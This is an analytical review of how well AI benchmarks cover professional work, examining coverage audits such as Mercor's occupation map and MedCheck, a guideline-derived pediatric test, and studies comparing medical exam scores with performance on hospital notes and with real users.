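The benchmark's makers could accurately report 60% coverage and a critic 15%. With a minimum of 20 items per category, coverage is higher when measured by hours than by number of categories, because the three best-covered categories are larger than average. The right minimum depends on what the categories are for. One item shows that the makers thought of a topic, but scoring the topic separately requires far more.

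*MedHELM* shows how much coverage depends on the minimum number of benchmarks required per subcategory. Its 35 benchmarks cover all 22 subcategories of the clinicians' list, which Bedi and colleagues call full coverage, but 15 subcategories have only one benchmark each. If the minimum were two, coverage would fall to 7 of 22, or 32%. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw robust conclusions about the thinly covered areas. Full coverage also doesn't make the average representative. *MedHELM* weights all 35 benchmarks equally, so clinical decision support, with ten, makes up 29% of the average, and administration, with five, makes up 14%. These shares depend on how many datasets the team found or built.

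The size of the categories matters as much as the minimum. For the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI has made public, Patwardhan and colleagues report coverage at three levels of O*NET:

| What they counted | Total | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71.4% |
| Work activities | 41 | 26 | 63.4% |
| Tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14.15% |

GDPval's full set of 1,320 tasks presumably covers more, but the items that cover "the majority of work activities" cover 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or about 14%. That percentage depends on the choice of total. The 1,470 tasks are probably those of the 44 chosen occupations, since *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) counts 18,796 task statements in a recent version of O*NET. The 208 covered tasks are about 1% of that larger total.

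Finer categories reveal more gaps but are harder to apply consistently. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* rejects O*NET's two more detailed levels of work activity for this reason and groups the task statements into 18 activities of its own. Broad categories can hide gaps, because a benchmark gets credit for a whole activity even when its items test only a fraction of it. Labels can also overstate coverage. Most GDPval tasks involve several O*NET tasks, so a request for a sales forecast might count as coverage of presentation skills because the forecast goes on a slide.

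Someone who suspects a particular gap can check for it without labeling the whole benchmark. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that retrieves items relevant to a given skill. A user can keep the skill fixed, such as writing code, and vary one feature, such as the programming language, to see which versions have few or no items. This works only for gaps that someone has thought to look for.

### Distances between texts

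A computer can also compare a benchmark with a field's documents without sorting either into categories. It gives each text an *embedding*, the kind of numerical representation of meaning that Kjorvezir and colleagues used to find near-duplicate questions. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, so a cluster of documents with few benchmark questions nearby suggests a gap in coverage.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, used this method to build PolyBench, a set of 24,883 questions about a university. For any point d on the map, they estimated how crowded its surroundings are, first with documents and then with questions:

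f(d) = (1 / mh) · Σ exp(−‖d − eᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Here, m is the number of texts, eᵢ is the position of text i, and h controls how quickly a text's influence fades with distance. They then calculated log(f_documents / f_questions). A positive value means the area has a larger share of the documents than of the questions. They generated new questions from documents in the largest gaps and repeated the process.

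This is a sensible way to decide where to add questions, but less suitable for measuring how much of the field they cover. Documents and questions each add up to a fixed total across the map, so unless the two are distributed identically, some areas will always count as gaps. Chen and colleagues handle this by flagging only differences above a chosen percentile, which they set to 0.6. If that means the 60th percentile, the method flags the top 40% of points however good the coverage is.

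The result also depends on which documents represent the field. Chen and colleagues report that 56% of PolyBench's questions are about staff and 22% are about courses. Only 11% come from frequently asked questions and online forums, which the team added to reflect what people want to know. The amount of material on a topic may not match how often people ask about it, as with the medical documents in NFCorpus, so filling every gap could make the benchmark less representative of students' questions.

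Embeddings can miss a detail that changes the correct answer, such as the pregnancy in the earlier example of two nearly identical questions about an infection. The distance between embeddings also doesn't show whether a reference answer is right, how hard the question is or how much harm a mistake would do.

Embeddings can exaggerate differences too. Chen and colleagues mapped several medical benchmarks, including MedQA and PubMedQA, and found that they occupied separate regions despite sharing topics. They took this as a sign that none covers the whole field. That may be true, but MedQA consists of exam cases and PubMedQA of questions about research abstracts, so some of the separation may reflect how the questions are written.

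*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, uses embeddings to check whether its model-written questions resemble those that human experts wrote for another benchmark. One of its measures, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity of questions within each set with the similarity between the sets. The discrepancy was small, which suggests that the model's questions are about as varied as the experts' and cover similar subjects. But the experts also wrote their questions for a benchmark, so both sets could differ from what people ask at work. A small discrepancy is also easier to interpret next to a baseline, such as the discrepancy between two random halves of the human questions.

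Another variation checks whether questions cover a single text evenly. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a program that compares each question with successive passages of the text and gives the highest coverage score when the questions are spread as uniformly as possible. It would give a low score to an exam that tests only the first chapter of a manual. It would also mark down an exam that concentrates on the emergency procedures and skips the list of suppliers, although that may be a reasonable choice.

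### Questions from a map of a guideline

In a few fields, an official document states fairly precisely what a professional should do. The World Health Organization's guidelines on the integrated management of childhood illness (IMCI), for example, are an 80-page handbook of flowcharts and checklists that takes a health worker from a child's symptoms to a treatment. In *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025) turned the handbook into a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts joined by labelled links, and had a program write questions from the links.

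The graph has five types of node, and every link has a condition at one end.

| Node type | Number | Example | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 31 | Very severe disease | |
| Symptom | 79 | Convulsions | Symptom INDICATES condition |
| Treatment | 84 | Give oral amoxicillin for five days | Condition TREAT treatment |
| Follow-up | 15 | Three days | Condition FOLLOW follow-up |
| Severity | 4 | Severe | Condition TRIAGE severity |

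The program visits each condition and follows all its links. A treatment link produces a question about which treatment a child with that condition needs. A symptom link produces two questions, one whose answer is the condition and one whose answer is the symptom. The links produce five types of question in all, each with four possible wordings. The program also picks a random age within the condition's range, which is either under two months or from two months to five years.

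Every question has one keyed answer and three wrong ones, which the program draws at random from nodes of the same type that suit the child's age. For a treatment question, it collects the treatments for every condition in that age group, removes the keyed answer and draws three of the rest.

Applied to the whole graph, this produced 432 questions. Lundin and colleagues put them to five models, and guessing would have scored 25%.

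| The question gives | The model must choose | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Condition | 118 | 80.5% | 64.4–81.4% |
| Condition | Symptom | 118 | 73.7% | 50.0–78.0% |
| Condition | Treatment | 130 | 68.5% | 44.6–68.5% |
| Condition | Follow-up | 29 | 62.1% | 41.4–62.1% |
| Condition | Severity | 37 | 54.0% | 46.0–59.5% |
| All questions pooled | | 432 | 72.0% | 51.0–72.0% |

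The models generally scored higher on recognising a condition than on how to manage it. An overall average would not show this difference, which is a good reason to prefer a test with known categories. The results for follow-up and severity are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about ±15 to 17 points.

The overall score depends on how the question types are weighted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 72% if every question counts equally and about 68% if every type counts equally, because severity and follow-up questions then make up 40% of the score instead of 15%. GPT-5.2 falls from 72% to about 66%, which puts it below o4-mini, a model it narrowly beats when every question counts equally. These gaps are too small to rank the models, but the handbook gives no reason to prefer either weighting, since neither reflects what health workers need to know most often.

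#### Is the coverage complete?

Lundin and colleagues claim "complete coverage of guideline relationships" in their abstract, but the phrase in their conclusion, "complete coverage of encoded relationships", is more accurate. The question counts imply that there are 314 of these relationships, and the program writes at least one question for each. A hand-picked set of exam questions doesn't guarantee this coverage. The program can also write new versions of the questions whenever someone wants a fresh test.

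The guarantee doesn't cover anything missing from the graph. Automated tools couldn't reliably read the flowcharts, which express some rules through colour and nested branches, so one of the authors built the graph by hand. This author, a physician with more than 15 years of practice and experience of using IMCI in sub-Saharan Africa, later reviewed the 432 questions too, so a mistaken or forgotten link could easily go unnoticed. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that other clinicians still need to validate the graph.

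Some rules also don't fit into single links. The handbook classifies a child as having "some dehydration" if the child has at least two of four signs, which include sunken eyes and restlessness. A link can record that sunken eyes indicate dehydration, but not that a second sign is necessary. The expert added notes to the graph where the logic was too complicated for a link, but the questions come from the links. A model could therefore answer every question about dehydration correctly and still overdiagnose dehydration in practice.

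Some questions can also have more than one correct answer. The program removes only the keyed answer from the pool of wrong options, so a condition's other correct treatments can appear among them. The graph has about four treatment links per condition. If a condition has four treatments and the pool starts with 70, about one question in eight will include a second correct treatment. The risk is higher for severity questions, because there are only four levels and every question lists all of them. The 37 severity questions cover at most 31 conditions, so some conditions seem to have more than one correct level, which could explain part of the models' low scores on severity. The expert's review may have caught some of these questions, but for the other question types the program can draw new wrong answers each time it runs, and nobody has checked all the possible combinations.

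The paper's questions can require fine distinctions. One sample question asks which condition a child with convulsions most likely has, and the keyed answer is "Very Severe Disease". The wrong options include "Severe Pneumonia or Very Severe Disease" and "Very Severe Febrile Disease with no Malaria Risk". The handbook treats convulsions as a general danger sign, which would put a child who also has a cough under the first of these wrong options and a child who also has a fever under the second. The key is defensible because the question mentions neither cough nor fever, but a model that picks another option may know the guideline quite well.

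Wording also seemed to affect the scores. One version of the follow-up question, about when the child should return, had the lowest accuracy for every model, between 14% and 57%. One version of a symptom question had 50% to 90%. Lundin and colleagues conclude that phrasing matters independently of the medical content, and they average over several wordings to reduce its influence. But the follow-up result is weak evidence for this, because 29 questions split among four wordings is only about seven each, so 14% is one correct answer and 57% is four. The wordings also seem to have been used for different conditions, so some may have been paired with harder facts.

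No health workers took the test, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 72% is hard to interpret. The model would be close to the level of experienced staff if they scored 75% because of ambiguous questions, but far behind if they scored 98%.

Even a flawless graph would not show how often each situation occurs. The number of questions about a condition depends on how many links it has. Among conditions with one severity level and one follow-up schedule, a condition with five symptoms and five treatments gets 17 questions, while one with one symptom and two treatments gets six. The second could be the common cold, which a clinic might see many times a day. A clinic could correct this by reweighting the questions to match how often each condition appears in its patient register.

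## Which parts of professional work do current benchmarks miss?

Comparing many benchmarks with the same outside list of work shows which gaps they share. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared the 72,342 tasks in 43 AI agent benchmarks with the O*NET database of jobs and with official figures on employment and pay.

### Computing dominates agent benchmarks

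Wang and colleagues took two lists from O*NET. One divides work into 23 job families, such as management, and divides those into occupations and tasks. The other has 41 activities that occur in many jobs, such as getting information, which the team calls skills. They used GPT-5 to label each benchmark task with every entry that applied from both lists. This produced a valid job family for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%.

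GPT-5 read only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. The team drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added few new categories. This kept the largest benchmarks from dominating the result. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop hold 68% of all tasks but make up only 14% of the sample. Counting every task could therefore give different shares.

The paper gives two accounts of how people checked a sample of GPT-5's labels. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, and agreement with the model was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. Either level of agreement is high enough to distinguish large categories from tiny ones. However, the students were judging labels that GPT-5 had already chosen, which probably made agreement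 higher than if they had labeled the tasks themselves. Some tasks also have no single right label. For example, a request to build a music recommendation system could count as media work or as computing.

Computing and mathematical work dominated the sample, although Wang and colleagues put it at only 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%. These are shares of 19,179 "examples", which are probably labels, since GPT-5 classified only 10,288 tasks and gave most of them more than one job family. The legal share is about 58 labels, so a few dozen mistakes could double or halve it, but legal work would still be a tiny part of the total.

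These neglected fields involve a lot of computer work. Another language model sorted O*NET's tasks into digital and physical ones, and classified 88% of management work, 71% of architecture and engineering, and 70% of legal work as digital. The model had only those two labels, and neither clearly fits a conversation with an unhappy employee. If it labeled such conversations digital, 88% is too high for management. But the gap doesn't depend on the exact figure. American employers pay managers $1,326.3 billion a year and computing staff $563.6 billion, according to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the audit. If only 44% of management work were digital, and pay were spread evenly over a manager's tasks, the digital part would account for about $584 billion, slightly more than all computing work.

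The benchmarks also concentrate on two of the 41 skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues stress that these account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, after weighting each skill by its importance in each job. Neither skill is unusually rare, since the average for the 41 skills is also 2.4%. It is more worrying that the benchmarks barely test interaction with other people, which is part of almost every job.

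The audit covers only benchmarks in which an agent acts in an environment over several steps, so it leaves out question-and-answer tests such as LawBench and MedQA. It therefore doesn't show that legal benchmarks of all kinds are scarce. Wang and colleagues note that question-and-answer tests already cover many simple subtasks in fields with few agent benchmarks. In law, there may be plenty of tests of whether a model can recall a statute, but there are very few of whether it can manage a case file.

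### Mercor's map of occupations

Mercor, the data company that makes the APEX-Agents benchmark, examined coverage in more detail in *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which maps 29 benchmarks to O*NET's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each benchmark item with every O*NET task the item seemed to involve, a method Mercor adopted from Wang and colleagues. A task counts as covered if at least five items match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered.

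By this standard, the benchmarks cover 208 occupations (23%) and 924 tasks (4.9%). Even in the covered occupations, most tasks have too few benchmark items to count as covered. These occupations average 4.4 covered tasks each, while O*NET lists about 20 for a typical occupation.

Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), describes a business that supplies data and evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies, and a map showing large gaps helps to sell both. To its credit, Mercor calls the results provisional and warns that any incomplete list of benchmarks will understate coverage, and that it cannot easily tell by how much.

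Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. This figure relies on estimates generated by a language model of how long each task takes. It also includes physical work, much of which a language model could not do. Coverage is still low for computer work alone. Wang and colleagues counted 5,806 O*NET tasks that involve a computer, and even if all 924 covered tasks were among them, coverage would be only about 16%.

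### Why the two audits give different figures

Wang and colleagues report that their benchmarks cover 56.5% of work domains, compared with Mercor's figures of 23% and 4.9%. Most of the difference comes from the size of the categories. The 56.5% is 13 of the 23 job families, and a family is much easier to cover than an occupation or a task.

The order reverses if we count Mercor's results by job family. At least one occupation is covered in 16 of its 22 families (73%), even though Mercor used fewer benchmarks and required five items. The choice of benchmarks probably explains this. Mercor limited how many it took from each family, largely because popular benchmarks contain so much software engineering and research. It also added its own APEX benchmarks, some of whose items are private. Wang and colleagues tried to include every work-related agent benchmark, so their collection is a better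 guide to what developers have built, while Mercor's is a better guide to how much a buyer could cover by choosing deliberately.

The two audits also answer different questions about each family, as the figures for legal work show.

| Job family | Share of examples (Wang and colleagues) | Occupations covered (Mercor) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | Largest share | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Legal | 0.3% | 5 of 7 (71%) |
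| Management | 1.4% | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 19 of 56 (34%) |

Legal work has high coverage but a tiny share of the examples. O*NET lists only seven legal occupations, so a few items can cover most of them, but those items barely affect an average over all the benchmarks. Mercor also found that coverage is uneven within legal work, with many items on lawyers' tasks and hardly any on those of legal secretaries or court clerks.

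Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models have nearly mastered, so a task that models do well can look untested on the map. A buyer can't tell from the map alone whether an empty square means that nobody has tested the work or that the available test has become too easy.

Neither audit can detect work that O*NET doesn't list. Stanford researchers looked for such work in a project called TaskNet by interviewing 132 people in six occupations. Nordqvist's *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (2026) reports that they identified 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET. The interviews matched 75% of the tasks that O*NET lists for those occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026). Some of the remaining quarter may be obsolete, and workers may simply have forgotten to mention the rest. Six occupations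 are too few to estimate how much O*NET misses overall, but the result is a good reason to treat both audits' coverage figures as approximate.

### Medicine: narrow benchmarks and uneven coverage

Agent benchmarks contain little clinical work, covering 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations on Mercor's map. Medicine has many benchmarks of other kinds. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited 56 of them, published between 2018 and July 2025, using MedCheck, their checklist of 46 criteria. GPT-4o suggested a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each criterion, and one of three researchers with experience in clinical informatics checked each suggestion against the benchmark's public documents. On five benchmarks that all three scored, their agreement was good (0.78 after correction for chance).

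The audit found 37 of the 56 benchmarks (66%) insufficiently diverse or representative. It also found that 28 (50%) did not align with any formal medical standard, such as the ICD, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.

Both figures are easy to overinterpret. Chen and colleagues gave a zero when they found no information, so the 50% includes benchmarks whose makers may have used a standard without documenting it. Their diversity score depended largely on breadth, which they measured as the share of the disease chapters and medical specialties on their lists that a benchmark covers. The average was 21.8%, and they scored benchmarks against it. A chest X-ray benchmark such as CheXpert should score low on this measure because it isn't meant to cover fields such as psychiatry. The 66% is therefore better evidence that individual benchmarks are narrow than that they misrepresent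 the fields they claim to cover.

Medical benchmarks cover diseases and specialties unevenly. Chen and colleagues counted how many benchmarks cover each of the ICD's disease chapters. Diseases of the muscles, bones and connective tissue had the most benchmarks, with 16, followed by skin diseases with 15, respiratory diseases with 14 and cancers with 13. Mental disorders, blood diseases and immune diseases were among the least covered. Among specialties, surgery had the most, with 12, followed by general practice with 11 and medical imaging with 9, while rehabilitation, occupational health and child health care had far fewer.

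These counts must be incomplete, because the 56 benchmarks include many broad exam collections, and it is hard to believe that only 16 contain a question about bones or muscles. The researchers may have counted only the topics mentioned in a benchmark's documents. The counts also don't reflect a benchmark's size, so one with three questions on skin disease would add as much as one with 3,000. The order of the chapters is probably more reliable than the numbers. Some gaps may also have narrowed, since benchmarks such as PsychiatryBench are not among the 56.

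### Dementia and cases outside the guidelines

In *ADRD-Bench*, Zhao, Nabrzyski and colleagues (2026) searched 12 public medical benchmarks for questions on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. Such questions made up 1,464 of 229,619 (0.64%) in the eight benchmarks where a model chooses an answer, calculates a value or spots an error, and 1,008 of 187,195 (0.54%) in the four where it writes free text.

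Whether that is too few depends on the target population. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate of 57 million people with dementia in 2021, about 0.7% of the world's population. The benchmarks are close to proportional by that standard, but they contain far too little about dementia for a clinic whose patients are mostly over 75. The percentages are also rough because the search relied on keywords such as "dementia" and "AD". It would miss an exam question that describes a forgetful patient without naming the disease, and it could wrongly count text in which "AD" means something else.

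The kind of dementia question in these benchmarks is a more serious problem than the number. When the researchers read the dementia questions from seven of the benchmarks, they found only seven about caregiving. A question about the causes of Alzheimer's disease doesn't test whether a model can help a daughter calm a father who becomes agitated every night. Zhao and colleagues filled part of this gap by writing 149 new questions from the training materials of an established American care programme. However, 120 of these are true-or-false questions, which can test whether a model recognises good advice but not whether it would give that advice to a relative.

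Benchmarks can also miss patients whom no guideline fits. A set of questions generated from a guideline, like the one on childhood illness, can cover the whole guideline and still include none of these patients. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected such cases from case reports, the short articles in which doctors describe unusual patients. They chose recent reports with few citations, reasoning that a much-cited case may already have influenced the guidelines. They used GPT-5.2 to turn 1,500 of the reports into questions about what to do next. Claude 4 Opus then changed details such as the patient's age or added an irrelevant illness, so that a model couldn't just match the question to the report. Eight physicians rated the results, and 639 questions remained.

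GPT-5.2 answered 56% of the questions correctly from memory and up to 82% when it could consult retrieved articles. The conditions for the 82% were favourable because the collection it searched included the reports on which the questions were based. A doctor with an unusual patient may not find such a closely matching case in the literature. The 56% may be too low, since the reference answer is whatever the reporting doctors did, and another specialist might reasonably have tried something else. The questions are concentrated in internal medicine (44%) and surgery (26%).

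It is harder to establish how often doctors see patients for whom no guideline exists. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which doctors carried out only 55% to 57% of guideline-recommended treatments, but those studies cover care that departed from an existing guideline, perhaps often through oversight. A hospital could get a better estimate by asking its doctors to spend a month flagging patients for whom they find no guideline.

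### Whose practice do the benchmarks describe?

Of the 56 medical benchmarks in the MedCheck audit, 45 (80%) use English and 17 (30%) use Chinese. Chen and colleagues found that other languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese and Russian, typically appear in two to six benchmarks each.

A benchmark's language does not reliably show which country's medicine it tests. MedMCQA is in English, but its questions come from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. It supplies 84% of the questions in the first group that Zhao and colleagues searched, so a simple pool of those questions would be mostly Indian. Translating an American exam into Portuguese adds a language but nothing about which infections are common in Brazil or which drugs a Brazilian clinic stocks.

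Measuring how much language and local practice affect scores takes two comparisons. Asking a model the same questions in English and Portuguese shows the effect of language. Comparing its scores on the translated questions with its scores on questions that Brazilian doctors wrote about their own patients shows the effect of local practice, as long as the two sets are about equally difficult. The number of benchmarks in each language doesn't show either effect, because a model might do equally well in a language with two benchmarks and in one with 45.

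The answer to a legal question often depends on the country, and also on the date, since legislatures change the rules. An employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason in Texas but not in Germany. Legal tasks also differ by country. Civil-law notaries, who draw up and certify property sales in Germany and France, have no close equivalent in the American legal system. Both of the large audits use O*NET, a database of American occupations, so they would not count it as a gap if benchmarks left out notaries' work. Mercor's finding that benchmarks cover five of seven legal occupations refers to American occupations.

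Benchmarks can miss patient groups in the same way. Child health care is one of the thinly covered specialties in the MedCheck audit, and only 14 of the 639 questions on cases outside the guidelines are about paediatrics. Chen and colleagues report that only 14% of the 56 medical benchmarks explicitly evaluate safety or fairness. Adding varied patients to existing questions solves only part of this problem. Lee and colleagues had Claude change a patient's age or ethnicity but kept the answer fixed. This is a useful test of whether irrelevant details affect a model's answer, but it can't show whether the model changes the treatment when a patient's age requires it.

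### Is convenience the reason?

Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers choose fields mainly for convenience, preferring tasks that are easy to describe in words and to check. The example of management supports this conclusion. Management is well paid and largely digital, so someone who chose tasks by economic value would include a lot of it. But it may take a year to find out whether a manager's decision was right, while a program can test code in seconds.

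Medicine offers similar but weaker support. Chen and colleagues point out that the best-covered diseases tend to have plenty of public scans and slides, whereas psychiatric diagnosis depends on interviews that are hard to standardise and rarely public. However, skin, joint and lung complaints are also very common, so benchmark makers who followed patient numbers might have chosen many of the same topics. Depression and anxiety are common too, so the scarcity of mental health benchmarks is better evidence that they chose topics for convenience.

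The benchmarks concentrate on lawyers, even though AI could assist legal secretaries and court clerks about as much, by Mercor's measure. Much of the secretaries' and clerks' work, such as preparing a filing in the format a court requires, should also be easier to grade than legal advice, so money is a likelier reason for the gap than convenience. Mercor found that a task was more likely to be covered if it belonged to an occupation with a larger total wage bill.

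Some of that pattern may come from how people chose the benchmarks and occupations. Mercor favoured economically valuable tasks when it picked its 29 benchmarks, and GDPval chose occupations partly by their total wages. Selecting this way will produce a link with wages whatever the rest of the field does. Still, these benchmarks show that some developers now choose work for its value and accept the cost of human graders.

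Developers might also test models where people already use them. This may explain why computing gets so much attention, since programmers adopted language models early. But it explains much less well which tasks benchmark makers choose within a field, because the study of WildChat conversations found that benchmarks didn't match what programmers ask. A proper test would compare each job family's share of benchmark items with its share of real requests to models.

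The most charitable explanation for the focus on coding is that software skills transfer to other work. An agent that can write programs can analyse a company's accounts or search thousands of contracts, so progress on coding tasks may bring progress elsewhere. Wang and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that general software benchmarks miss much of what is specific to other fields. They did not measure transfer. In their analysis of recorded attempts, agents did better on self-contained work than on finding information or coordinating with others. This is only weak evidence that some skills lag behind, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

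Researchers could measure how well coding skill transfers by comparing models with similar general ability but different coding scores, to see whether those with higher scores also do better at legal and management work. Even a strong result would be a better reason to train models on code than to test them only on code. A law firm would still need to know whether its model had learned the relevant law, which a programming test doesn't measure.

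## Do scores on the chosen questions predict performance in real work?

A benchmark with large gaps could still be useful if its scores predicted how well models do the work it leaves out. Researchers can test this by matching benchmark items to real cases that call for the same knowledge and running the same models on both. They can then check whether a model that gets an exam question right is more likely to be right about a matching patient, and whether the models rank in the same order on the benchmark and on real cases. The two checks can give different results. If every model did 30 points worse on real cases, the benchmark would rank the models correctly but overstate each one's performance by 30 points.

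Benchmark makers rarely run such tests, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a position paper on AI in education, healthcare and software. The MedCheck checklist from *Beyond the Leaderboard* includes a criterion for evidence that scores correlate with clinical performance, but a small preliminary study is enough for full marks.

### Exam questions and hospital notes

In March 2025, Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA against records from a large academic medical centre. They classified the correct answer to each exam question as a drug or a diagnosis and gave it a standard medical code. For each question, they looked for about ten clinical notes that mentioned the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", where a doctor records what is wrong and what to do about it. They deleted the plan and gave the models the rest of the note in place of the exam's tidy case description,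 keeping the original question and answer options.

They reported results for GPT-4, Llama 3 and five open medical models of that generation. The last column below is calculated from the other three and assumes that every question had the same number of notes.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital notes | Notes for questions it got right | Notes for questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
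| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

The models' rankings on MedQA did not predict their rankings on clinical notes well. Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA but first on the notes, while GPT-4 dropped from second to sixth. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two sets of scores modest, but the seven pairs in the table give −0.06, which is close to zero. With only seven models, that estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7. GPT-4 also often failed to give any answer on the notes, and excluding GPT-4 changes the correlation to 0.18.

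The item-by-item result is more favorable to MedQA than Alaa and colleagues suggest. They compare the fourth column with the third and conclude that a correct exam answer adds little, but the third column includes the notes in the fourth. PMY MedLlama answered 75% of the exam questions correctly, so three-quarters of the notes in its overall result are for those questions. Comparing them with the notes for questions it got wrong is more informative. Its accuracy was 45% on the first group and (0.36 − 0.75 × 0.45) / 0.25, or about 9%, on the second. The difference is at least 17 points for five of the seven models. Some of it may come from the repeated answer options, because a model that favors one option in the exam may choose it again whatever the note contains.

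The matching of exam questions to patient notes is another weakness, as Alaa and colleagues partly acknowledge. A note can mention a drug because the patient has taken it for years, while the exam question asks which drug to start. The exam's answer would then be wrong for that patient, and a model that answered correctly for the patient would lose a point. In other notes, the part of the assessment left in the text may have named the diagnosis and made the question too easy.

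They also tested content validity. They used a program to extract standard medical concepts from the notes and from 1,273 MedQA questions, and found more concepts in the real notes than in MedQA's cases. They then used a language model to sort the questions, 100 inpatient notes and 100 outpatient notes into 15 kinds of task, such as diagnosis, treatment and side effects, and found that MedQA favours diagnosis. However, the model saw only the "Assessment and Plan" section of each note, which is bound to be largely about treatment, so the real imbalance is probably smaller.

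### Newer models on real cases

Work on newer models also finds that exam scores are a poor guide to clinical performance, though it doesn't repeat the matching. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces MR-Bench, a test of reasoning about clinical records. Several small models with extra medical training, including MedGemma-4B, had improved on exams such as MedQA but did worse on MR-Bench than the general models they were built from. Large general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did much better on MR-Bench than the small specialised ones.

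*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) used 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much harm taking or omitting it would cause. The team then calculated how 31 models' scores on these cases correlated with their results on existing benchmarks.

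Two general benchmarks predicted the safety of models' medical advice better than MedQA, a medical exam. Safety, a measure of how much harm the advice would avoid, had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote on pairs of answers. Its correlation with MedQA was not significant. Even the correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about 41% of the variation in safety between models. MedQA did predict restraint, the tendency to avoid actions of doubtful value (0.51), but no benchmark predicted whether a model would recommend everything important.

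Doctors also selected these cases, choosing them from 4,356 consultations for their detail and clinical significance. Reviewers added missing details or made small changes to the recommendations in 61% of the cases. The cases are much closer to practice than exam questions, but they leave out straightforward visits and hospital inpatients.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

A model can do well on realistic cases and still be of little help to the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a scenario about a patient at home, then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a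 search engine or a trusted website, and the other participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and named a relevant condition significantly more often.

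In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below 94.9%, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary information. People also often failed to use what the model had told them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions in people's final answers were correct, so people could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

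MedQA scores did not predict how well people did when they used the models. The team selected 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions as the scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' accuracy on the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The two scores were also largely uncorrelated across scenarios, but some scenarios had very few matching questions, which weakens this evidence. Tinnitus had six, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 16 percentage points.

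Tests in which a language model played the patient did not reliably predict how real people would do. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they had trouble with different scenarios.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or panic. A later version of the NOHARM study suggests that people still make poor use of good advice. It includes a randomised study in which doctors could consult GPT-5.4. Access to the model improved their treatment plans, but many made little use of it and left out good recommendations it had given them. If they had adopted all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's own plans.

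### Is it the questions, the format or the user?

Differences between benchmark scores and performance in real work can have several causes, which require different remedies. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one factor at a time.

*From Small to Large* (2026) changed only the format of medical exam questions. When models had to answer without seeing the options, their average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The questions were the same, so their selection can't explain the drop. Some of the drop may be unfair to the models, because a question written for four options can have other reasonable answers once the options are removed. Still, doctors don't have four options to choose from when they treat patients, and the two models that lost the most accuracy were specialised medical ones.

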